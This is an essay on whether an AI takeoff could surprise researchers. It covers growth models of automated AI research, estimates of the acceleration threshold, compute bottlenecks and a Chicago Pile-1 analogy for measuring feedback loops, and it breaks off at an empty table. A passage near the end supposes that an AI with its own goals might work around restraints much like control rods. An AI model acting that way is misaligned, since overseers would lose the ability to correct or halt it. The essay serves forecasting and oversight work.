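# Could a sudden AI takeoff catch researchers by surprise, and what would show that it is near?

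## What a takeoff is and what would count as a surprise

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the transition, over weeks or decades, from systems of roughly human ability to systems far more capable than any person. An intelligence explosion is a narrower concept. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI itself, so that advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the article with, among others, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

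Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, don't set a speed at which fast progress becomes an explosion, and they call any cut-off fairly arbitrary. A 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, reported by Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, used a specific cut-off of technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years because AI had automated most research and development. A speed-up across technology in general is a bigger event than the one Chan and colleagues describe. AI progress could speed up tenfold for a while before progress in medicine or energy sped up at all.

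### Good's argument

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage he expected an "explosive" development in science, meaning one far faster than any before it.

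Good gave the argument its standard form a few years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

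Good's conclusion needs a premise he did not spell out, because even if a machine can design a better one, the next improvement may be smaller or take longer. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes the process as a chain in which each AI system creates the next, and he deliberately includes chains whose gains soon dwindle. Whether a chain accelerates depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find and how long each system takes to create the next.

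Good also described a more capable machine than his argument requires. The machine only has to surpass people at AI research, not at everything. It could still be bad at many other tasks, so anyone who judged the state of AI by how well it handles housework or contract law might miss the signs of a takeoff.

### How AI helps to build AI

AI research is a cycle. Someone proposes a change to how a system learns, writes the code, runs an experiment on computer chips, reads the result and keeps the change if it helped. After many such rounds, a company trains a new system with all the changes it has kept. AI can take over parts of this work a little at a time, and Ord lists several cases. Researchers used AI in 2016 to find better procedures for training neural networks, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an operation that training repeats many times. By 2026 AI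 was helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Ord calls all of these minor examples because people still did the rest of the work.

The company can then use the new system to help build its successor, and can run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that these copies could equal a workforce of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate starts from OpenAI's computing power, which is enough to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a language model produces). On one set of research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million. This assumes systems that match human experts but cost no more to run than today's, which nobody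 has shown to be possible. Chan and colleagues also list obstacles that slow the loop: easy ideas run out, experiments need chips and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more regardless of the number of researchers.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops by what the AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, and the main delay is training a new leading system, which takes about three months. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which factories then need many months to produce in quantity. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots construct more chip factories, each of which takes years to build.

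In a software-only takeoff, the software loop drives the takeoff by itself while the stock of chips stays about constant. This kind matters most for surprise. Davidson and colleagues think it has the greatest potential to happen suddenly, although they doubt that even it would be extremely sudden, because training takes time. It is also the hardest kind to see from outside, because it could run inside existing data centres, whereas a chip factory is visible for years during construction.

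Sceptics reply that an intelligence explosion has never happened. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls it an elegant theoretical possibility that sixty years of effort have failed to produce. Predictions with dates have certainly done poorly. In 1962 Good guessed 1978, and he later thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. But his argument applies only once machines can do AI research. For most of those sixty years they could do almost none, so the absence of an explosion is weak evidence about what will happen when they can.

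By 2026 that condition no longer looks remote. AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and those companies aim to automate the rest of the research. Chan and colleagues think the gains are still below the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

### Speed, continuity and surprise

Arguments about takeoff often confuse three properties: speed, continuity and surprise. Speed is how long the change takes. Continuity is whether the change follows the earlier trend; a jump well above that trend is a discontinuity. Surprise, unlike the other two, depends on what the observer expected, so the same change can surprise a minister but not an engineer.

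The term "slow takeoff" is confusing because writers use it for very different lengths of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses it for months or years. The chapter cites the researcher Paul Christiano's description of a slow takeoff as an Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster, which at the top of that range would fit a century of change into one year.

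Many writers also use "slow" when they mean "smooth". An essay on the forum LessWrong, *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, tentatively argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time than a sharp one, because AI contributes to the development of more AI from early on. A sharp takeoff would tend to mean that nobody seriously applied AI to that work until near the end. Even the possibility that a smooth takeoff is faster is reason to keep the two words separate.

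CeSIA distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its continuity, but then describes continuity as a measure of "surprise", which seems to be a mistake. A smooth trend can surprise people who never plotted it or who expected it to level off, and people can foresee a discontinuity. CeSIA's own example of a discontinuity is the nuclear weapon, a sudden jump in explosive power. The physicists at Los Alamos had spent two years working towards that jump, while most of the world learned of it from the news in August 1945.

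Leaving continuity aside, a takeoff can be fast or slow and expected or unexpected, which makes four cases. It would be fast and expected if a company's measures of AI-driven research climbed for a year, outside auditors confirmed them, forecasters named a likely date, and a decade of progress happened in six months around that date. The same six months would be fast and unexpected if there were no published measures or outside auditors, and outsiders found out when the company released a system several generations ahead of its last one. A slow and expected takeoff might run for twenty years, with AI overtaking human researchers at one task after another roughly when forecasters had predicted.

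A takeoff can be both slow and unexpected, and this is the easiest case to forget. For example, AI's share of research could rise gradually over ten years. Each year, most experts would attribute the gains to bigger data centres and predict a plateau. By the time they changed their minds, human researchers would be contributing very little.

### Surprise about what, and for whom

A person can be surprised that a takeoff happens at all, by when it starts, or by how fast it goes. Someone can easily foresee one of these and still be surprised by another. I. J. Good, for example, expected an intelligence explosion but was badly wrong about the date.

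Opinion is split on whether a takeoff will happen. In the 2023 survey that Hastings-Woodhouse reports, 53% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely, so a large minority would be surprised by one. Expectations about timing are unstable even for the earlier milestone of human-level AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Forecasts that shift this much in a year are a weak basis for confidence about when a takeoff would start. Estimates of its speed vary even more. Davidson and colleagues think the handover from human-driven to AI-driven progress could take anything from months to decades, and that the pace of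 progress could double over that period or rise a hundredfold.

Errors about speed probably do the most harm. A government that expects a takeoff in 2035 loses a year of preparation if it happens in 2034. But if the government expects the takeoff to last ten years and it lasts six months, most of its plans are useless.

A takeoff could surprise some groups and not others. Staff of the leading companies work with new systems before anyone else does. Other researchers depend largely on publications and released products, governments on what companies report to them, and the public on the news and the AI it uses. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation of AI research could take place without anyone outside the companies seeing it. Company staff could be surprised too. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that training runs produce abilities that surprise the developers, and she thinks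 that people could easily cross the critical threshold without realising it.

For any of these groups, avoiding surprise takes five things:

1. A sign exists. Something measurable changes before the takeoff, or early enough in it to count as a warning.
2. Someone can observe it. A number in a company's internal records is no use to a government without access to them.
3. Someone looks. People can have access to the evidence and never examine it, or examine it once a year.
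4. Those who look believe it. They can read the number correctly and still explain it away. Good remarked in the 1960s that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.
5. Enough time remains to act.

All five conditions have to hold together. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. The 80% is invented, and the conditions are not really independent (an obvious sign is easier to believe than a faint one), but the example shows how a group could be likely to meet each condition and still more likely than not to be surprised.

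The condition about time stretches the ordinary meaning of surprise, because a takeoff can count as a surprise even if people see it coming. A warning that comes too late to use leaves them no better off than no warning, and how late is too late depends on what they need to do. A company can halt a training run within hours, while a legislature may need a year or more to pass a law. Sarma and colleagues apply the same reasoning to monitoring, arguing that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

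## The threshold at which AI progress would sustain its own acceleration

Writers use "the threshold" for three different events, so people who want warning of a takeoff first have to agree on which one to watch for. The first is AI reaching human-level ability at AI research. The second is companies automating all of that research. The third is AI progress starting to sustain its own acceleration, so that it keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computing power. The first can happen without the second, and the second without the third. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that people often confuse these events.

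### Ability, automation and acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at an equal cost. The cost condition matters because a system could match human experts but work far more slowly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers one that has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies of it would do the work of a few thousand people, about as many as the leading companies already employ. Even if a system is cheap, regulation or slow adoption could keep human researchers in their jobs.

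Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either, although Good assumed it would. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce improves, progress jumps at full automation and then slows down. In an example from Forethought, software quality doubles in the first month after full automation, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software gets about 30 times better in ten months, then improves much more slowly in the following years. This "fizzle" is hardly reassuring, since the leading systems improve very roughly 30-fold in a year today, and these gains would start from systems that can already do all AI research.

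Self-sustaining acceleration is the threshold that matters most for a takeoff. It is also the hardest to recognise, because it depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Nobody can measure that by testing a single AI system, however capable.

### The growth model

Most attempts to locate the threshold use an equation that economists developed to describe innovation. Chan and colleagues write it as:

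dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises over time (t).
- E is effective research labour, meaning the amount of research work that people and AI systems do between them.
- λ (lambda) is the return to having more researchers at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
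- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a 10% improvement is as easy for advanced software as for primitive software. The higher β is, the more labour each further 10% takes.

The threshold follows in a few steps:

1. After full automation, AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. In symbols, E = kA, where k is a constant.
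2. Putting kA in place of E gives dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β).
3. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, meaning the percentage by which software improves per month or year. It equals k^λ × A^(λ−β).
4. That growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β.

Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. When r is 1, software improves at a constant percentage rate, and when r is below 1, it keeps improving but at a declining percentage rate.

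The first step is the weakest. It fits software that gets cheaper to run, but AI also gets more capable, and it is unclear how many average researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour still rises in proportion to A, which they call potentially questionable.

AI progress accelerates even as ideas get harder to find, if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime. Forethought illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more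 than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 8 months.

The same algebra shows that acceleration could begin before full automation. Suppose people still do part of the research, so that a 1% improvement in software adds less than 1% to effective labour. If r is 1.5, progress still accelerates if that improvement adds more than about 0.67%. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition by adding up all the routes by which better software speeds up the next improvement. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in software quality raises the speed of improvement by more than 1%. The effect of better software on that speed can weaken as well as strengthen, so AI progress could cross the threshold, accelerate for a while and drop back below it.

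### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example using estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three fields of AI research. The central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39.

The growth rate depends on A raised to the power λ − β, which is 0.39. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate becomes about 1.31 times higher, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to halve the computing power needed for training. The next doublings take about 3.4 months, 2.6 months and 2 months. All nine take about 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five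 weeks.

This calculation is cautious in one respect: it starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of AI researchers. Its λ of 1.40 is harder to defend. That value means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace, whereas Ord, describing the same model, takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time tend to duplicate each other's work. Researchers may help each other enough to explain the higher value, but the estimate may also include progress that came from bigger computers.

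The threshold depends only on r, the ratio of λ to β, but the speed beyond it depends on the difference between them. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.6, as in a later Forethought forecast, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the last. Progress then takes about three years to reach the tenfold pace, instead of 17 months.

### How much the data can support

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten if the model is right, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. The data for the other two fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), are compatible with a fizzle.

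The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they assume the data and the model are right. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field. That count misses ideas from neighbouring fields, but a wider count would include people whose work didn't contribute to the progress being measured. They measured output by the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to use a trained system. Nobody knows whether research reduces the two at similar rates.

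Growth in computing power is probably a more serious problem. Researchers had far more of it each year over the period the data cover, and some software ideas help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Estimates that credit all such progress to researchers make r look higher than it would be in a software-only takeoff. Other omissions make r look lower. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, and they treat a brilliant researcher as equivalent to some number of mediocre ones.

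The corrections are large enough to decide whether progress would accelerate. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden start with an r of 1.4, estimated for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, and raise it to 4 for improvements after training. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines on which to find new ideas, and to 1.2 because returns worsen as the easy ideas run out. That final figure is their median, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the probability that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60%. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, which doesn't support a confident claim in either direction.

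### Computing power and other frictions

The basic model treats labour as the only input to research, but AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers and the same chips, the researchers might have to wait for computing time. That depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily a company shifts from one input to another when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits how fast research can progress.

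Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the staff numbers, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, so labour could easily replace computing power, but −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

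Both answers come from the same history, in which raw computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive. If the elasticity is 2.58, an explosion requires the familiar condition that r is above 1. If it is near zero, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI help.

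In the middle case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, the model multiplies r by labour's share of research input. Ho and Whitfill put computing power's share at about two-thirds. That leaves a third for labour and cuts their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold. An assumption about computing power can therefore affect the result more than the estimate of r does.

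Neither of Whitfill and Wu's results should carry much weight. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated research computing power from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. In the version with a near-zero elasticity, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they say the estimate from that version could be badly wrong.

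Knowing how far small experiments can predict what works in large systems would settle the matter. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from training runs with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at such predictions to remove the bottleneck.

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies already get around this by having a model attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of its answers. AI research suits this method fairly well, because a system can make a change and test whether it helped. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment, so an acceleration in AI research might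 not carry over to other subjects.

Some research tasks, such as choosing which line of research to pursue, may resist automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: it does more research with the same computing power, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Tasks in this model complement each other, so cheaper AI labour cannot fully make up for a task that still needs a person. Chan and colleagues point to theoretical work in which automation still produces an explosion if it spreads fast enough in both software and hardware research. There are no data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

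Training time is another constraint, but Forethought concludes that long training runs would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. It suggests that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could train a new system in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Companies can also improve an existing system without training a new one from scratch.

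### What the forecasts add

Davidson and Houlden's forecast combines several of these uncertainties in a simulation. The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays constant. Software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, and then accelerates or slows down depending on r. Improvement stops once software has become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. They call this limit a massive uncertainty.

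They give a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. For the same amounts of progress in four months or less, the probabilities are about 40% and 10%. They have little faith in the exact numbers. The simulation uses the middle case for computing power, an elasticity of 1, and assumes that people never pause the work to check on safety or legal risk.

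Much of the compression of several years of AI progress into one comes from the initial jump in the pace of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software progress at eight times its old pace would produce about four years of overall progress per year. Three years of progress could therefore happen in one even if r were slightly below 1 and progress were already slowing down. Anyone who watched only for self-sustaining acceleration could miss a change almost as disruptive.

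### Progress comes in rounds

When r is above 1, software quality in the growth model reaches infinity on a particular date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen. He argues that the model gets even the approach to that date wrong, because it treats improvement as a continuous flow. In reality, an AI system helps to build a better one, which can contribute only when it is finished.

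The generation time is the time that one such round takes. If it never falls below three months, there are at most four rounds a year, and each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total gain over any limited period is also finite. The curve can approach a vertical line only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, so that an unlimited number of rounds fits into a limited period.

Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research take 2 years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so they then think twice as fast, and the next doubling takes 1 year. Later doublings take half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, so an infinite number would fit into 4 years. This requires the doubling times to shrink fast enough. If they were 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so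 on, their total would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote.

AI progress reaches an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks fast enough, however large the gain per round. When it shrinks that fast, even a constant gain is enough. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but such changes are only a tiny part of what makes a system better. It takes months to show that a new training method works, and new chip-making equipment can take decades.

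The threshold would still exist if this objection is right, because the gain per round can increase each time, accelerating progress, even when the rounds have constant length. Ord's result rules out the last and steepest part of the curve. He finds it plausible that the pace would climb from its human level as AI shortens the rounds, settle at a much faster but constant percentage rate once they can get no shorter, and finally level off. That could still be dangerous. If AI made everything happen ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

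In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, while a large training run today takes three months or more. Unless training runs became several times shorter by then, or most of the gains came from changes that need no new training run, the pace of progress would stop rising before it reached ten times today's.

Rising growth rates are weaker evidence of an explosion than they seem. Suppose a measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. The standard model would suggest that the measure will become infinite at a finite date, but growth rates could keep rising in this pattern forever without that happening. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how the process will continue. A measured response above 1 is evidence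 for an explosion and one below 1 is evidence against it. But measures of AI ability are rough, and when the response is close to 1, small errors can reverse the forecast.

He therefore suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the trial-and-error training that follows it. Companies can record those times much more precisely than they can measure intelligence. If the time from one trained system to its successor fell from three months to six weeks and then to three weeks, that would be a reason for concern even if nobody could agree on how much better each system was.

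## How a takeoff could be fast and still be seen coming

Few people still expect AI to go from human level to far beyond it overnight. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, writes that people on the fast side of the debate now expect steady progress followed by an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. There could still be years of warning before such a short explosion if something measurable changed during that time.

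The argument that it would has four premises:

1. The feedback loop gets stronger gradually. Its strength is the amount of further improvement that each improvement causes, and the threshold is the point where that strength reaches 1.
2. People can measure the strength, or something that moves with it, while it is still below 1.
3. The measurements follow a pattern regular enough to show where the threshold lies.
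4. Somebody takes the measurements.

A process can meet all four premises, as the first nuclear reactor did, and still be violent once it reaches the threshold, because none of the premises limits its speed after that point.

### Chicago Pile-1

On 2 December 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi started a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) uses the pile to introduce the idea of an intelligence explosion. He says he is not arguing by analogy and only wants to start with a simple process.

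When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can hit and split other uranium atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round. Every chain dies out if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1. Each layer the team added to the pile raised k by making a neutron more likely to hit uranium before it escaped.

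Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously, so a pile is active even below the threshold. Each of these neutrons leads to k neutrons in the next round, k² in the round after that, and so on, for a total of 1/(1−k). With k at 0.9 the total is 10, at 0.99 it is 100 and at 0.999 it is 1,000. Because the total rises so steeply near the threshold, it is a poor guide to how far away the threshold is. Its inverse, 1−k, is much easier to read because it falls in a straight line as k rises and reaches zero when k reaches 1.

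Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and the next morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi (1952) reports in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that the foil gave 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36 and 12,400 at layer 54. A bigger pile would have been more active even with a constant k, so Fermi corrected for size by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius by the activity. The result fell from 390 at layer 15 to 149 at layer 36 and 9.5 at layer 54, and he estimated that it reached zero at about layer 56. Well before that layer, the team inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and removed them once a day to check how close the pile was to a self-sustaining reaction. They stopped building at layer 57, when k was about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out.

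The US government's account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, also includes a graph of the raw activity, which it calls "less useful but more direct and dramatic". Following AI through record benchmark scores is like looking at that graph.

Fermi's numbers don't quite fall in a straight line when plotted against layers, because k did not rise by the same amount with each layer. Lines drawn through the earlier values reach zero too soon, which is at least the safe direction for an error. The line through the values for layers 29 and 36 reaches zero at about layer 49, seven layers early. The line through layers 45 and 51 gives layer 54, and only the last pair, 51 and 54, gives layer 56.

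The measurements also corrected the team's predictions. The team had planned a full sphere and built the pile inside a tent of rubberised balloon cloth, in case they had to pump out the air to reach the threshold. They reached it before the sphere was complete. Fermi concluded that earlier tests of the materials had probably put k too low by 0.003 or 0.004. That error is small, but it is five to seven times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile's k exceeded 1.

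Some details in the popular versions need correcting, though none of the corrections affects the argument. Yudkowsky says the reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the resulting increase as 16,000-fold. Fermi reports a doubling about every minute with all the cadmium out, and gives two minutes as the relaxation time, in which the activity grows about 2.7-fold. The retellings may have confused the two figures, or the last rod may have been only partly out that afternoon. Yudkowsky's time of 3:25 p.m. is also out of date, since according to Atomic Archive the accepted time is now 3:36.

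Just above the threshold, the reaction's speed depends on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons from splitting uranium that come out late. Yudkowsky points out that without them k would have been 0.9946, below the threshold. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the activity would have doubled every tenth of a second. A rise in k of little more than half a percent therefore separates a reaction that people can control by hand from one that they can't. Fermi's curve didn't show this second boundary, but he knew about it because he understood neutrons.

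### Measuring the loop in AI research

The first premise is fairly plausible for AI. Companies hand research tasks to AI a few at a time, and Paul Christiano has argued more generally that progress towards powerful AI will be gradual. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the strength of the self-improvement loop as a ratio. The numerator is the amount by which better AI raises the productivity of later AI research, minus what is lost in testing and building the next system. The denominator is the rate at which further progress gets harder. In this model, the ratio can cross 1 with no visible change, because the gains at first grow so slowly from one development cycle to the next that they look like ordinary acceleration.

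Like the late neutrons, the length of the cycle would give people time to react. If the strength is 1.2, a gain can grow by at most 20% in each cycle, however many researchers there are. With the half-year cycle that Burtsev assumes, the gain would take almost two years to double. But people would have to know that the crossing had happened, and they couldn't tell from the pace of progress. More chips or more staff can speed up AI progress without making the loop any stronger, and a loop that has just crossed 1 may speed it up very little. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

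An AI company could in principle copy Fermi's method and watch how much the loop multiplies each improvement, but its rounds are far too long. At a strength of 0.9, an improvement eventually leads to ten times its own size, and 90% of that total arrives only after 22 rounds. Those rounds took one night in Fermi's pile, but would take 11 years at a company with half-year cycles. People therefore have to estimate the strength from a single round, by working out how much a given gain in AI ability speeds up the research that follows.

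Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. By their calculation, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They use speed-ups reported by AI engineers to estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own). Dividing 9 by 15 gives a strength of about 0.6, and they find ample evidence that this strength has been rising.

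That is a measurement below the threshold, as the second premise requires, but a poor one. The whole estimate rests on engineers' reports of their own speed-up, which are weak evidence. Estimates of how much more efficient AI software becomes each year range from about 3-fold to 10-fold. There are no public figures for how much companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call their result back-of-the-envelope, and the true strength could easily be 0.4 or 0.9.

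A company could also measure its own loop correctly and still miss the threshold. Burtsev shows that several organisations can each be below 1 while the group is above it, because they learn from one another. If two companies each have an internal strength of 0.8 and each gains another 0.3 from the other's advances, together they are at 1.1. If each reported 0.8 to a regulator, the regulator could wrongly conclude that the group was below the threshold.

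The third premise, extrapolation, is the weakest. Fermi had a dozen points on his curve, and his early lines still missed by several layers. For AI, we have only one estimate of the strength and the direction in which it is moving. If the strength rose from 0.6 by 0.1 a year, it would reach 1 in four years, and if it rose by 0.4 a year, it would get there in one. We can't tell from the public data which rate is right. The rise could also stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development much more than with others, and some of those parts have limited room for improvement. For example, if a piece of code already uses 50% of a chip's potential, AI can at most double its speed. Progress could then accelerate for a while and stall on the parts where AI helps less. So an extrapolated date could be too early or too late, whereas Fermi's early lines all erred in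 the safe direction.

As for the fourth premise, Fermi's team both ran the pile and read the counters. In AI, the companies hold most of the necessary records. Cunningham and colleagues say that arguably the most important empirical exercise in the field is to estimate the loop's strength, track it and project when it might pass 1. They can't do this well without data that only the companies have.

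### What Fermi had that AI researchers lack

Fermi had a tested theory. Herbert Anderson, who worked on the pile, recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Chicago Pile-1* that Fermi calculated the new reading with a slide rule and announced it before each movement of the control rod, and that he was right each time. Nobody can make similar predictions for AI. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that level of precision, but he hopes researchers can answer the cruder question of whether self-improving AI would cross the threshold at all.

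Even a good theory leaves some risk. OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office, quotes the official historians of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who still called the experiment a "gamble" in the middle of a big city. *If Anyone Builds It* describes Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test with three times the expected yield. Its designers knew that one form of lithium in the fuel would react but wrongly assumed that another would not.

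Fermi also had a single quantity to measure, because a neutron at layer 15 of the pile is the same as a neutron at layer 57. AI researchers have no such unit, and Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to weigh gains in efficiency against gains in ability. A curve drawn with the wrong weights might reach the threshold years before or after the real feedback loop does.

Fermi also had cadmium control rods, any one of which could bring the pile below the threshold, and safety rods that would drop in automatically if the activity rose too high. An AI company can stop its own training run but not its competitors', and nobody has tested a way to hold a whole industry just below the threshold. Yudkowsky also points out that a heap of uranium will not try to push the rod back out. An AI system with its own goals might look for a way around any restraint, as people and companies often do.

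Without anything like control rods, people need more warning of an AI takeoff, though it is no harder to foresee. Fermi could safely take his reactor up to the threshold and slightly past it because he could bring it back within seconds. People who need a year to slow down have to act on measurements made a year before the threshold, when their estimate of where it lies is less accurate.

### How much warning the pace of progress gives

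If nobody measures the loop and people simply wait for AI progress to speed up, the growth model shows how long they would have. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The infinite series of doublings therefore takes 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) months, or about 19, at which point the model reaches its asymptote.

The time left at any point before then is 19 months divided by the current speed-up, so when progress is twice as fast as at the start, 9.5 months remain. The table applies this to someone who notices a faster pace and then spends six months confirming it.

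| Pace when first noticed | Months since the start | Months left before the asymptote | Pace after six months of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
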